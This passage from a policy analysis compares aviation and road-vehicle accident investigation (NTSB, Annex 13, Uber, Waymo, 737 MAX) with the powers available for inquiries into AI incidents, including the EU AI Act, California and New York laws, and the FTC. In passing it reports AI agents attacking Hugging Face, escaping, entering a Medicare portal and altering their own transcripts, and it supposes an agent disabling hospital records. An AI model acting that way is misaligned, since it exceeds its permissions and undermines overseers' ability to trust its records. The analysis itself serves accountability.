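Unlike the Cyber Safety Review Board, the NTSB can compel people to give it evidence. Under section 1134 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, its investigators may enter an accident site and inspect any related record, including electronic records. In 2024 Congress added a power to require recorded information, help with reading it, and the design data that investigators need to simulate the accident. The power covers operators, manufacturers, and manufacturers' suppliers, subsidiaries and parent companies. Power over such related companies would be very useful to a British inquiry that could otherwise reach only a developer's sales office.

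But the NTSB can summon witnesses and evidence to its hearings only from within the United States. Section 1113 of the same title of the U.S. Code lets it ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena wherever the recipient lives, "is found, or does business". An American investigator with similar powers over AI could therefore subpoena OpenAI and Anthropic, which are based in the United States.

U.S. law also protects aircraft wreckage from the moment of the accident. Under section 1155 of the U.S. Code, anyone who knowingly removes, conceals or withholds part of the aircraft without authority can go to prison for up to ten years. Britain's offence of destroying documents, by contrast, applies only once an inquiry exists. An American rule for AI equivalent to section 1155 would make it a crime to delete an agent's logs after a serious incident, even before anyone opened an investigation.

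The NTSB has too few staff to have experts on every aircraft engine or braking system, so it invites the companies involved to help. Under this party system (NTSB, *The Party System*), a manufacturer's engineers join the fact-finding, report to the NTSB's investigators, and check the factual reports for accuracy before the NTSB publishes them. Companies may not send lawyers or take part in the analysis, but they can submit their own view of the cause for the public file.

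A company can lose its place in an investigation. In April 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal Model X crash because Tesla had released information before the investigators had checked it, according to Fortune (2018). The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that "uncoordinated releases of incomplete information" did not serve the public. An AI company would also be tempted to release information early, because the first explanation people heard might affect its share price and whether it kept its customers.

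The party system would suit AI in one respect, because a developer's engineers know the model best. But they could also steer investigators towards explanations that suit the developer. The NTSB guards against this partly by employing enough experts of its own to notice when it happens. An inquiry with two machine-learning researchers on loan would have much weaker protection.

### Early findings and limits on their use in court

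The NTSB tries to finish an investigation within 12 to 24 months, according to NTSB's *The Investigative Process*. It publishes early facts and can issue urgent recommendations while the investigation continues. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. According to NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, investigators found the airspace design dangerous and issued urgent recommendations in March, and the transportation secretary acted on them immediately. The NTSB held a public hearing that summer, which lasted 33 hours over three days, and concluded the investigation around the first anniversary of the crash.

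Congress has also barred the use of any part of the Board's report on an accident as evidence in a civil claim for damages. The bar does not cover the investigators' factual reports, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions*. In a case about a helicopter company, a federal court in Washington state struck out an NTSB report and parts of an expert's opinion that relied on it, although the other side argued that factual information from an investigation was admissible (Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*).

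This gives companies less reason to dispute the Board's conclusions line by line. Cooperation still carries risk, because victims' lawyers can use the facts and the bar does not expressly cover criminal trials.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was night, and the car was driving itself, with one employee behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Uber gave the NTSB a comprehensive set of data from the trip and, at the investigators' request, played back what the sensors had recorded. The NTSB used this to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

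| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary and not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Switched between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
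| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so the software planned to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the software suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

The employee took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

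Whenever the software changed its classification, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking across the road. The design also made no allowance for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk. When the software finally recognised the emergency, it waited a second before acting because Uber had worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. Even then, it was not designed to brake hard if braking could only make a collision less severe. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving.

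The investigators could explain the crash without knowing why the software reclassified the pedestrian each time. Reclassifying her was dangerous because Uber's engineers had written a rule that discarded her tracking history with each change. A frontier AI agent also has some parts that people wrote, such as its permissions and the software that carries out its commands. An investigator could examine them in the same way, but might find that they had all worked as intended and that the model had issued the command to delete the files.

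Much of the report concerns Uber, whose self-driving division had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. In autumn 2017 it had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. Cameras filmed the remaining employee, but Uber rarely checked the footage. The employee in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone and glanced at it 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. She had completed the same trip 73 times without trouble, which may explain why she had stopped paying attention. Arizona had barely supervised the tests. Its oversight committee for self-driving vehicles met only twice, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

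The NTSB published its preliminary report on 24 May 2018, just over two months after the crash. In it, the NTSB already reported that the system had detected Herzberg about six seconds before impact and that Uber had disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control (Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018)). The final report is dated 19 November 2019, 20 months after the crash.

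Uber made changes before the investigation ended. Investigators told the company about safety problems as they found them, and when Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it had put a second employee back in each car. The new software kept an object's history when its classification changed and no longer delayed emergency braking. In a simulation run by Uber, this software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and avoided the crash. The result is encouraging, but Uber had an obvious interest in it.

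### Waymo and the school buses

The NTSB is now investigating driverless cars. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The NTSB published these facts 50 days later in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Waymo and the school district are parties to the investigation.

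The NTSB later added a similar incident from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. The NTSB is also investigating a Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January (NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026)). Both investigations were still open in June 2026, and the Austin one was still open in September. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final Austin report to take 12 to 24 months.

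Waymo has updated its software under a recall, and on 9 November 2026 the US road safety regulator began reviewing whether the update had fixed the school bus problem. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the regulator said most of the incidents had happened after November 2025, when Waymo reported that the update was complete. In the January incident, the car had stopped correctly but a person had told it something false, which suggests one reason why a software update might not be enough. An investigation that looked only at the AI would have missed the person's role.

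### Annex 13 and crashes that involve several countries

Aviation also has rules for obtaining evidence from abroad. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets out in advance which countries take part in an investigation. The country where the accident happened leads. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and manufactured, and where its operator is based, can each appoint an accredited representative, who may bring advisers from the airline or manufacturer. These representatives can examine the wreckage, see the relevant evidence and comment on the draft report. Any other country must supply relevant information if the lead investigators ask for it.

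The lead country must send out a preliminary report within 30 days. It should publish its final report within 12 months if possible, and otherwise issue a statement on each anniversary of the accident. If another country disagrees with the draft, the lead country must either amend it or, on request, attach that country's comments. The annex says the sole purpose of the investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability.

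Countries use these rules routinely. The NTSB leads or supports American participation in more than 450 new foreign investigations a year. A small country whose investigators have never taken apart a Boeing flight computer can therefore get help from the people who built it without asking an American court for a subpoena.

### The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Indonesia led the investigation, and the NTSB took part with advisers from Boeing and the US aviation regulator. The flight data showed that an automatic system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Indonesia published a preliminary report within about a month and a final one in October 2019, just inside the 12-month target. The final report criticised MCAS for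 relying on a single sensor and Boeing for not telling pilots about the system. It also found faults in maintenance and in the crew's response.

The investigation was a success in both reach and technical capacity. Indonesian investigators got detailed information about a foreign company's software and explained how it had contributed to the crash. The investigation was also fast by the standards of public inquiries.

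But the early findings did not prevent a second crash. Under Annex 13, investigators could establish the facts but had no power to ground an aircraft. In November 2018 Boeing and the American regulator told pilots how to respond if the nose kept moving down, and airlines kept flying the 737 MAX. On 10 March 2019 MCAS pushed down the nose of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which crashed, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the model.

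Ethiopia led the second investigation and issued its preliminary report within 30 days. Its final report did not appear until December 2022, well over three years after the crash, and the NTSB disputed it. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had helped cause the crash, but said the report had not properly addressed the crew's actions. Ethiopia blamed the sensor's failure on an electrical fault, while the NTSB thought that an object, probably a bird, had hit the sensor. France's investigators, who had also taken part, shared the NTSB's concern about how the report had treated the crew's performance.

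Ethiopia's report did not attach the NTSB's latest comments, so the NTSB published them itself. Annex 13 gave the NTSB a right to have its objections attached, but nobody could force Ethiopia to respect it. Both sides had some stake in the findings, since Ethiopia's government owned the airline and the NTSB came from the country that had built and certified the aircraft. The public could at least read both accounts, because the NTSB had seen enough of the evidence to write its own.

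A similar argument would be likely after an AI failure. The country where people died might blame the developer, while the developer's government might blame the hospital that set up the agent. If both governments had access to the same logs, outsiders could compare their reasoning.

### Annex 13 for an AI agent

Suppose the San Francisco company's agent from the earlier example is running in a data centre in Ireland when it disables the British hospitals' records. Annex 13's roles would translate roughly as follows.

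| Role in aviation | Nearest AI equivalent | What that country could provide |
|---|---|---|
| Country of the accident, which leads | Britain, where the patients died | The damaged systems and the hospital staff |
| Country of design and manufacture | The United States, where the company trained the model | The weights, training records, test results and engineers |
| Country of the operator | Britain if the hospitals operate the agent, or the United States if the developer does | The agent's instructions, permissions and logs |
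| Country asked for information | Ireland, where the data centre is | Server records and any local copies of the logs |

A treaty like this would help a British inquiry a great deal. Under it, the United States could send an accredited representative with the developer's engineers, and the Irish government would have to supply relevant information it held. But Britain could not use the existing treaty, and no comparable one covers AI. The United States also has no body like the NTSB for AI agents to send the representative, although members of Congress have proposed new bodies.

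Even with a treaty, Britain would start from a worse position than a country investigating a plane crash. That country usually has the wreckage and often the flight recorders, and needs foreign expertise to understand them. Britain would have the damaged hospital computers but might lack both the expertise and the best evidence. Under Annex 13, the country where the accident happened notifies the others, but in the Medicare case OpenAI knew about the intrusion for weeks before Australia did. An AI treaty would therefore need to make developers, or their governments, notify the country where the harm occurred.

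Aviation authorities agreed long ago on what a flight recorder must store and how well it must survive a crash. No such standard exists for AI agents, so one company might keep every command for years while another might delete its logs after a month. A recorder would also have to be outside the agent's control, because the agents in the Hugging Face attack altered some of their own transcripts.

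The definition of an accident is just as important, because it determines when the duties begin. Annex 13 defines an accident as an event during the operation of an aircraft in which someone dies or is seriously injured, the aircraft is significantly damaged, or it goes missing. The Medicare agent hurt nobody and apparently broke nothing, so a definition based on injury and damage would exclude that case. One that included every unauthorised action would cover a vast number of trivial cases. Annex 13 has a separate category for serious incidents, meaning events that nearly became accidents, and an AI treaty would probably need one too. Governments would still have to decide when an agent that escapes but does no harm has nearly caused an accident.

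Some AI failures would also have no single location. If the organisations that OpenAI notified about its agents were in 30 countries, each country could claim the right to lead the investigation. Governments have less reason to agree on who leads than they had in aviation, where most countries have airlines that fly abroad and might need help from others. Only a few countries have frontier AI developers, so those countries would supply most of the evidence and receive little in return.

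### Britain's inspectors for self-driving vehicles

Britain has already legislated for an accident investigator for one kind of AI. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving authorised self-driving vehicles on British roads. Under the Act, their role is to understand and reduce risks, not to establish blame or liability. They can enter premises, examine evidence and require people to provide information, much like Britain's air and rail accident investigators. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, so the inspectors will probably have no cases until then.

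The inspectors could not investigate a hospital's AI agent and, like any inquiry, they would have trouble enforcing a demand in California. But the Act gives the government more leverage over a foreign company than the *Inquiries Act 2005* does. Under the scheme, a self-driving vehicle needs authorisation before it can use British roads, and the government can suspend or withdraw it. A company that hid evidence after a crash would risk losing its British business. A general-purpose AI model needs no such authorisation, so its developer has less to lose by refusing to help.

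### No-blame investigation and accountability

The case for leaving blame out of an investigation is that people tell the truth more readily when the investigator is not trying to punish them. An engineer who had dismissed a warning might admit it to a safety investigator but not to a barrister at a televised hearing. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *NTSB Investigation Process* explains that, under federal rules, NTSB investigations are not meant to determine anyone's "rights, liabilities or blame". The argument is especially strong for AI, because investigators may need candid engineers even to tell them which of a million logs to open.

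A no-blame report can still criticize a company harshly. The NTSB said Uber's "inadequate safety culture" led to the weak risk assessments and poor supervision that contributed to Herzberg's death. But it found that the probable cause was that the employee in the car failed to watch the road. Arizona prosecutors had already decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. They later charged the employee, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. The NTSB did not make those decisions, and the employee had ignored a clear rule against using her phone. Still, the outcome would reasonably trouble anyone who thought the managers who removed the second employee deserved some of the punishment.

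Besides recommendations, bereaved families usually want to see executives answer questions, and they may never learn from a technical investigation who decided to sell an unsafe product. After the 737 MAX crashes, much of that information came from a congressional committee, which obtained Boeing's internal messages. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the American regulator. The crash investigators had explained what MCAS did, but it was not their job to decide whether Boeing had lied about it.

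A government could use both approaches after an AI disaster. A safety investigator could secure the logs in the first few days, test the model and publish the basic facts within weeks. If those facts suggested that managers had hidden or ignored warnings, a statutory inquiry could then question them in public. The inquiry would already have a technical account that might otherwise take it a year to assemble.

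The arrangement would need a rule about what the safety investigator shares with the inquiry. If engineers knew that everything they told the investigator would reach the inquiry, they would be as guarded with the investigator as with the inquiry. The safety investigator could hand over the logs, documents and test results while keeping its interviews confidential. The inquiry would have to question the engineers again, and some would say less the second time, but the records would help the inquiry's lawyers challenge them.

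## How long inquiries take, and how soon a model is replaced

A statutory inquiry into an AI failure would probably take years, even with a safety investigator's technical account to start from. Statutory inquiries that published their final reports in the five years to February 2025 took nearly five years on average, according to the UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025). Anthropic released five new versions of Opus, one of its most capable models, in the twelve months from September 2025.

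### What the averages count

The Institute for Government's average of just over three years is lower because it goes back to 1990 and includes non-statutory inquiries, which have taken half as long as statutory ones. Andrew Williams, a law professor at Warwick, gives about two and a half years in *Public inquiries* (2026), a paper for the Nuffield Foundation, but his figure comes from a study published in 2017.

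The Institute measures from a minister's announcement to the final report. Its figures and the government's average both leave out inquiries that are still running, such as the one into undercover policing, which a minister announced in 2015. Both therefore probably understate how long a large inquiry now takes. Inquiries also vary widely in length. One into a minister's conduct in 2001 took 45 days, while one into the deaths of children in Northern Ireland's hospitals took more than 13 years.

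The cost of inquiries has risen faster than their length. The average inquiry cost £8.2 million between 2005 and 2014 and £69.4 million in the following ten years, according to the Institute for Government, although inquiries record their costs in different ways. Lawyers are the largest expense, and accounted for 36% of the cost of an average inquiry according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into government funded inquiries* (2018). In Scotland, 11 statutory inquiries had cost £258.8 million by September 2025, according to the Scottish Parliament's *Report on the Cost-effectiveness of Scottish Public Inquiries* (2025).

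The British Covid-19 inquiry had spent £204 million by the end of 2025, a minister told parliament (Parallel Parliament, *Covid-19 Inquiry*, 2026). That is a little under £5 million a month, less than half what OpenAI was spending on computing to search its own records.

### Where the time goes

Much of the delay comes before an inquiry is set up. Jenni Richards, the lead lawyer for the inquiry into infected blood products, told MPs that it had started more than two decades late, which was one reason it took so long (Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026)). Witnesses die or forget in that time, and an AI developer's logs may be lost much sooner.

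After a minister announces an inquiry, it still needs a chair and agreed terms. The government announced an inquiry into a mental health trust in north-east England in December 2025, and it still had no chair in September 2026. The inquiries into Edinburgh's trams and the poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko each spent a third of their time setting up. Since October 2025, a department that wants an inquiry has also had to submit a business case to a Cabinet Office minister before the request reaches the prime minister, as Baroness Anderson told the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament, 2026). This may prevent some badly planned inquiries, but it adds a step before anyone can demand evidence.

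Disclosure comes next, and the barristers' chambers 25 Bedford Row calls it "often the battlefield when it comes to delay". The undercover policing inquiry took five years to reach its first hearing, partly because it was arguing with the Metropolitan Police about what it could disclose. In the National Audit Office's sample, inquiries considered an average of more than 52,000 documents and heard about 200 witnesses. An inquiry into an AI failure would have far more records to choose from and would need to decide early which ones it wanted.

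Warning letters then delay the report. They added at least six months to the inquiry into Mid Staffordshire's hospitals, by one estimate reported in Local Government Lawyer. Sir Brian Langstaff, who chaired the infected blood inquiry, defended the process to MPs, saying that people have little chance to answer back once a report is out. A developer's lawyers could use the process to dispute every technical sentence, but its engineers could also use it to point out real mistakes, which a panel of non-specialists would be likely to make.

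Prosecutions can delay an inquiry for much longer, though it does not always have to wait for them. In Northern Ireland, the Muckamore Abbey Inquiry examined the ill-treatment of hospital patients while prosecutors were taking alleged abusers to court. The minister refused one defendant's request to suspend the inquiry until the trial was over, and in 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal. If the Grenfell inquiry had waited for criminal trials, it might not have started yet. In May 2026, almost nine years after the fire, the police were still promising to send their files to prosecutors by September.

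The last cause is how much ministers ask an inquiry to cover. The Covid-19 inquiry's terms of reference have 37 sub-clauses on the factual narrative alone, and its chair has divided the work into ten modules. Emma Ireton, who teaches public inquiry law at Nottingham Trent University, blames pressure for an inquiry that will "do it all". An AI inquiry could easily become as large if its terms covered jobs, copyright and the future of the industry as well as the accident.

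### Commissions that reported within a year

Some large investigations have been much faster, including three well-known ones into a nuclear accident, the loss of a space shuttle and an automated system for recovering welfare debts.

| Commission | Set up | Final report | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, United States | April 1979 | October 1979 | Less than seven months |
| Challenger, United States | February 1986 | June 1986 | Four months |
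| Robodebt, Australia | August 2022 | July 2023 | Less than eleven months |

All three inquiries had deadlines. President Reagan gave the Challenger commission 120 days, and President Carter gave the Three Mile Island commission about six months. The Robodebt commissioner, Catherine Holmes, was due to report in April 2023 and got an extension of less than three months.

The evidence was also readily available. NASA had the shuttle's flight data, the recovered wreckage and thousands of engineers, and it did much of the analysis for the commission. Robodebt was the Australian government's own scheme, which used averaged income figures to claim debts that many people did not owe. The government had already conceded in court that this was unlawful, so Holmes could concentrate on who knew and what they did about it.

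Three Mile Island is a closer comparison for AI because private companies built and ran the reactor. But those companies were American, the reactor was in Pennsylvania, and Congress gave the commission subpoena power within weeks. A British panel could copy the commission's deadline but could not give itself the same access to a developer in San Francisco.

Britain has had fast inquiries too. The Bichard Inquiry, which followed the murder of two schoolgirls in Soham, took eight months and led to a national system of criminal record checks for people who work with children. It was non-statutory and heard public evidence on only 16 days, compared with almost 400 for the Grenfell inquiry. The murderer's trial had already finished, so the inquiry did not have to establish who had killed the girls or avoid prejudicing a jury.

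### How soon Anthropic replaces a model

Anthropic publishes the dates when it withdraws its models, so its Opus line is easy to follow. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that a "deprecated" model still works but has a retirement date, and that requests to it fail once it is retired. The table also shows when GitHub removed each model from Copilot, its coding assistant.

| Model | Released | Removed from GitHub Copilot | Anthropic's retirement date |
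|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 17 February 2026 | Notice given on 5 June 2026 |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 1 September 2026 | 22 January 2027 |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 1 September 2026 | Not before 5 February 2027 |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | None announced by 31 July 2026 | Not before 24 July 2027 |

Two more versions, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, were available by the end of July 2026, when GitHub recommended them as replacements for older models (GitHub, 2026). OpenAI's models have been replaced on Copilot about as quickly. GitHub dropped GPT-5 in February 2026, about six months after its release, and suggested GPT-5.2 instead (GitHub, 2026).

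Customers can lose a model sooner if they rent it through another company. The German IT firm T-Systems set 30 November 2026 as the last day for Opus 5, just over four months after the model's release, and recommended Opus 5.5 instead (T-Systems' *Scheduled for Retirement*). So if a hospital had rented its agent through a reseller, the reseller might no longer be able to run the model, in which case investigators would have to ask the developer.

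An inquiry may still be able to examine a model after it has been retired. Anthropic keeps the weights of its public models and still offers Opus 3, which it has retired, to paying subscribers. It has not promised to keep offering every model after retirement.

### One failure on three timetables

Suppose the hospital agent in the earlier example ran on Opus 4.1, the newest Opus model at the time, and disabled the records systems on 1 September 2025. Suppose also that three investigations began that day, although in practice they would probably have started later.

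| Investigation | Reports in | New Opus versions by then | Could a customer still rent Opus 4.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month review | March 2026 | Two | Yes, from Anthropic |
| One-year commission | September 2026 | Five | Probably not |
| Five-year inquiry | September 2030 | About 25, at the same pace | Almost certainly not |

The last row is a projection, and the pace could change a good deal by 2030. Version numbers are also a crude measure, because a new version can be anything from a few fixes to a very different model. Still, the hospital would probably have moved to a newer model before even the one-year commission reported.

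Only the six-month review would have a reasonable chance of informing other customers about the model while they were still using it. Something similar happened in Australia in 2026, when a government review produced recommendations in under seven weeks, but it did not investigate the model itself. To publish a warning within six months, a statutory inquiry would have to get its technical evidence in the first few months, when British inquiries are often still hiring staff.

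### Whether late findings are useless

By 2030 few people would need to know how to configure Opus 4.1 safely. Ireton makes the general point that when an inquiry takes too long, the regulations and institutions it set out to improve may have changed, making its recommendations less useful. Politicians also change. Britain had five prime ministers during the seven years of the Grenfell inquiry, and the minister who receives a report may feel little responsibility for acting on it.

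A technical finding can stay useful for longer if the inquiry publishes the test that produced it. Suppose its experts discovered that Opus 4.1 tended to delete records when it could not complete a task. They could give each new model the same task and see whether it also deleted records. The finding about the old model would then be a warning about a type of behaviour, and the government could keep using the test after the inquiry closed.

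Findings about organisations have often remained relevant for a decade or more. A House of Lords committee found that hospital deaths in Mid Staffordshire, which an inquiry reported on in 2013, might not have happened if the health service had followed the recommendations of a 2001 inquiry into a hospital in Bristol. Sir John Saunders, who chaired the Manchester Arena inquiry, found that some failings identified after the London bombings of 2005 had happened again in Manchester in 2017. In both cases, nobody had acted properly on the earlier findings.

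AI companies may change faster than hospitals. OpenAI said it would rewrite its safety rules within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, so a report published in 2031 on how its staff handled alerts in June 2026 could describe procedures that no longer existed. The reasons for a bad decision would probably last longer. If managers had released a model early because a competitor was about to release one, their successors would face the same pressure with the next model. An inquiry could also still help victims get compensation, since the model's age hardly matters for that.

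### Interim reports, deadlines and permanent staff

An interim report is the most obvious way to publish urgent findings early, and there is some evidence that it works. Before it had finished, the infected blood inquiry recommended interim payments of £100,000 to some victims because many did not have long to live, and the government made the payments. Langstaff, who chaired the inquiry, told the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee that when public safety may be at risk, an inquiry should make a recommendation as soon as it is confident of the facts. He added that ministers should not wait for an inquiry to tell them to act.

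The Manchester Arena inquiry published its report in stages. In the first volume, published in June 2021, it called for a law requiring venues to prepare for terrorist attacks. Parliament passed one in 2025, almost four years later. If a government took as long to act on an interim report about an AI agent, it would lose most of the benefit of getting the report early.

Early findings may also need correcting, as they did when outside researchers received more transcripts from the Hugging Face attack. A first interim report on an AI failure should therefore probably be modest. It could leave the cause until later and cover what the agent did, whether other customers were using the same version, and which records the developer had agreed to keep.

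A cruder way to shorten inquiries is to set deadlines. The UK Parliament's *Lords committee calls for major overhaul of public inquiries* (2024) lists a timescale for each inquiry among the main recommendations. The committee proposed that ministers consider setting an indicative deadline, which the chair would need permission to exceed. The UK Government accepted this but said that deadlines might need revising, since nobody knows at the outset how much evidence there will be. In January 2026 a peer went further and asked for fixed limits on time and money, according to Westminster Brief.

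The American and Australian commissions show that a tight deadline can work when the evidence is available. A tight deadline is riskier when the company under investigation controls the evidence, because the company could delay until the panel ran out of time. With a fixed end date, the Horizon inquiry's chair could not have postponed so many witnesses when the Post Office disclosed documents late. An AI inquiry might do better with a firm date for its first technical findings and a flexible one for the rest.

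Permanent staff should reduce the time inquiries take to set up. Britain has had a small version of this since 2019, when the Cabinet Office created an Inquiries Unit to advise departments and new inquiry teams. Its record is disappointing. The Home Office and the prime minister's office decided to hold a national inquiry into grooming gangs without consulting the Cabinet Office. Guidance also requires each inquiry's secretary to write a paper on the lessons learned. The Institute for Government found that at least 25 inquiries had finished since that rule began, but very few had produced a paper by December 2025. Chairs and secretaries told the institute they felt they were starting from scratch.

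The unit mostly offers advice and templates, so its record is weak evidence of what a permanent team of investigators could do. Langstaff pointed to Britain's rail accident investigators, who had begun work on a recent crash and quickly published an explanation.

Andrew Williams proposes a larger change, a permanent Council of Inquiries that would advise parliament on when to hold an inquiry. Parliament could then order one if the government had failed to. This would help if ministers were reluctant to investigate an AI company they hoped would invest in Britain. But his criteria for an inquiry include a failure by the government or a public body, which might be hard to show if the developer was mainly at fault. They also require that other methods of justice have been exhausted. If British Columbia had such a rule, an inquiry into the Tumbler Ridge shooting would have to wait for an inquest,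 a privacy investigation and dozens of lawsuits in California.

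## Laws and proposals for inquiry-style powers over AI incidents

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has several powers over American AI developers that a British inquiry would lack. It can demand documents about a general-purpose model, test the model and fine a company that refuses. In the United States, most laws and bills about AI incidents require companies to report them, but few give anyone the power to check the reports.

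### What the European Commission can demand

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can require a model's provider to hand over the documentation the Act makes it keep and any other information needed to assess its compliance. If that isn't enough, Article 92 lets the Commission, or independent experts it appoints, evaluate the model, with access to source code if necessary. A provider that refuses or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal. Under the Act's timetable, it could start using these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

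The Act covers any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Article 54 also requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, who must keep a copy of the technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. In the hospital example, a similar British rule would have required someone in the country to hold at least the basic technical file.

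However, the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission might therefore have no power over an unreleased model like the one that entered the Medicare portal. The rules on general-purpose models also do not let the Commission question an engineer under oath. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets, and the Commission has no duty to publish what an evaluation finds, so even after a thorough investigation the public might learn only that a company had paid a fine.

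Providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for a serious injury.

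If the hospital agent had failed in Munich, the AI Office would have overseen the model, while a German authority might have overseen the hospital system built on it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents make it harder to divide responsibility this way and could delay intervention. They also doubt that governments have enough technical expertise. If the hospital system counted as high-risk under the Act, its maker would have a separate duty to report serious incidents. However, the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

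### California, New York and the Federal Trade Commission

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards can also count, but only if the episode shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI therefore probably would not have had to report the Medicare breach.

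The law gives the Office no power to demand logs or question staff. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation and may be able to use general subpoena powers to investigate violations. Because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, California would not need another government's help to enforce a demand against either company. The public cannot get incident reports through records requests. From 2027 the Office must publish an anonymised annual summary, but a foreign inquiry probably could not use it to work out which company to ask about which event.

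New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and covers large developers whose models are available in New York, even if they are based elsewhere. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator, and this office will publish annual reports. Like SB 53, the Act is mainly a disclosure law. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe and Asia and found that American state laws generally require companies to report, assess or disclose risks, without letting officials halt a system.

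The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has stronger powers to gather evidence. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. If a company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The FTC could also subpoena a foreign developer with an American office, but it would have trouble enforcing a subpoena against one with no US presence.

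The FTC is investigating whether the companies treated consumers unfairly or deceived them. If a developer had promised hospitals that its agent could not delete records, although its own tests showed that it could, the FTC would have a good reason to obtain those tests. It would have a weaker case for investigating an unreleased model that escaped from a laboratory, unless the escape contradicted something the company had told its customers. The agency must also keep most of what it obtains confidential while it investigates. It can publish reports in the public interest, leaving out trade secrets, but its findings usually appear in a complaint or a settlement. A settlement might benefit consumers and still leave engineers in other countries without an explanation of what the model did.

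### Bills that require reports

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, called it "a targeted bill" in a statement from Obernolte's office.

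Any developer that trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Losing control of a model would count as one even if nobody was hurt. Larger developers would also need an annual independent audit, and the largest, roughly five companies, would have to retain a licensed verification organisation to assess them continuously.

The bill requires an incident report to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, and leaves any other requirements to future regulations. The officials who received the report could not subpoena the logs. The commerce secretary could suspend a model by finding, in writing, that it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, such as 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage in one incident. But the secretary would have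 to base that finding largely on what the developer and its auditors had reported, and then defend it at a hearing.

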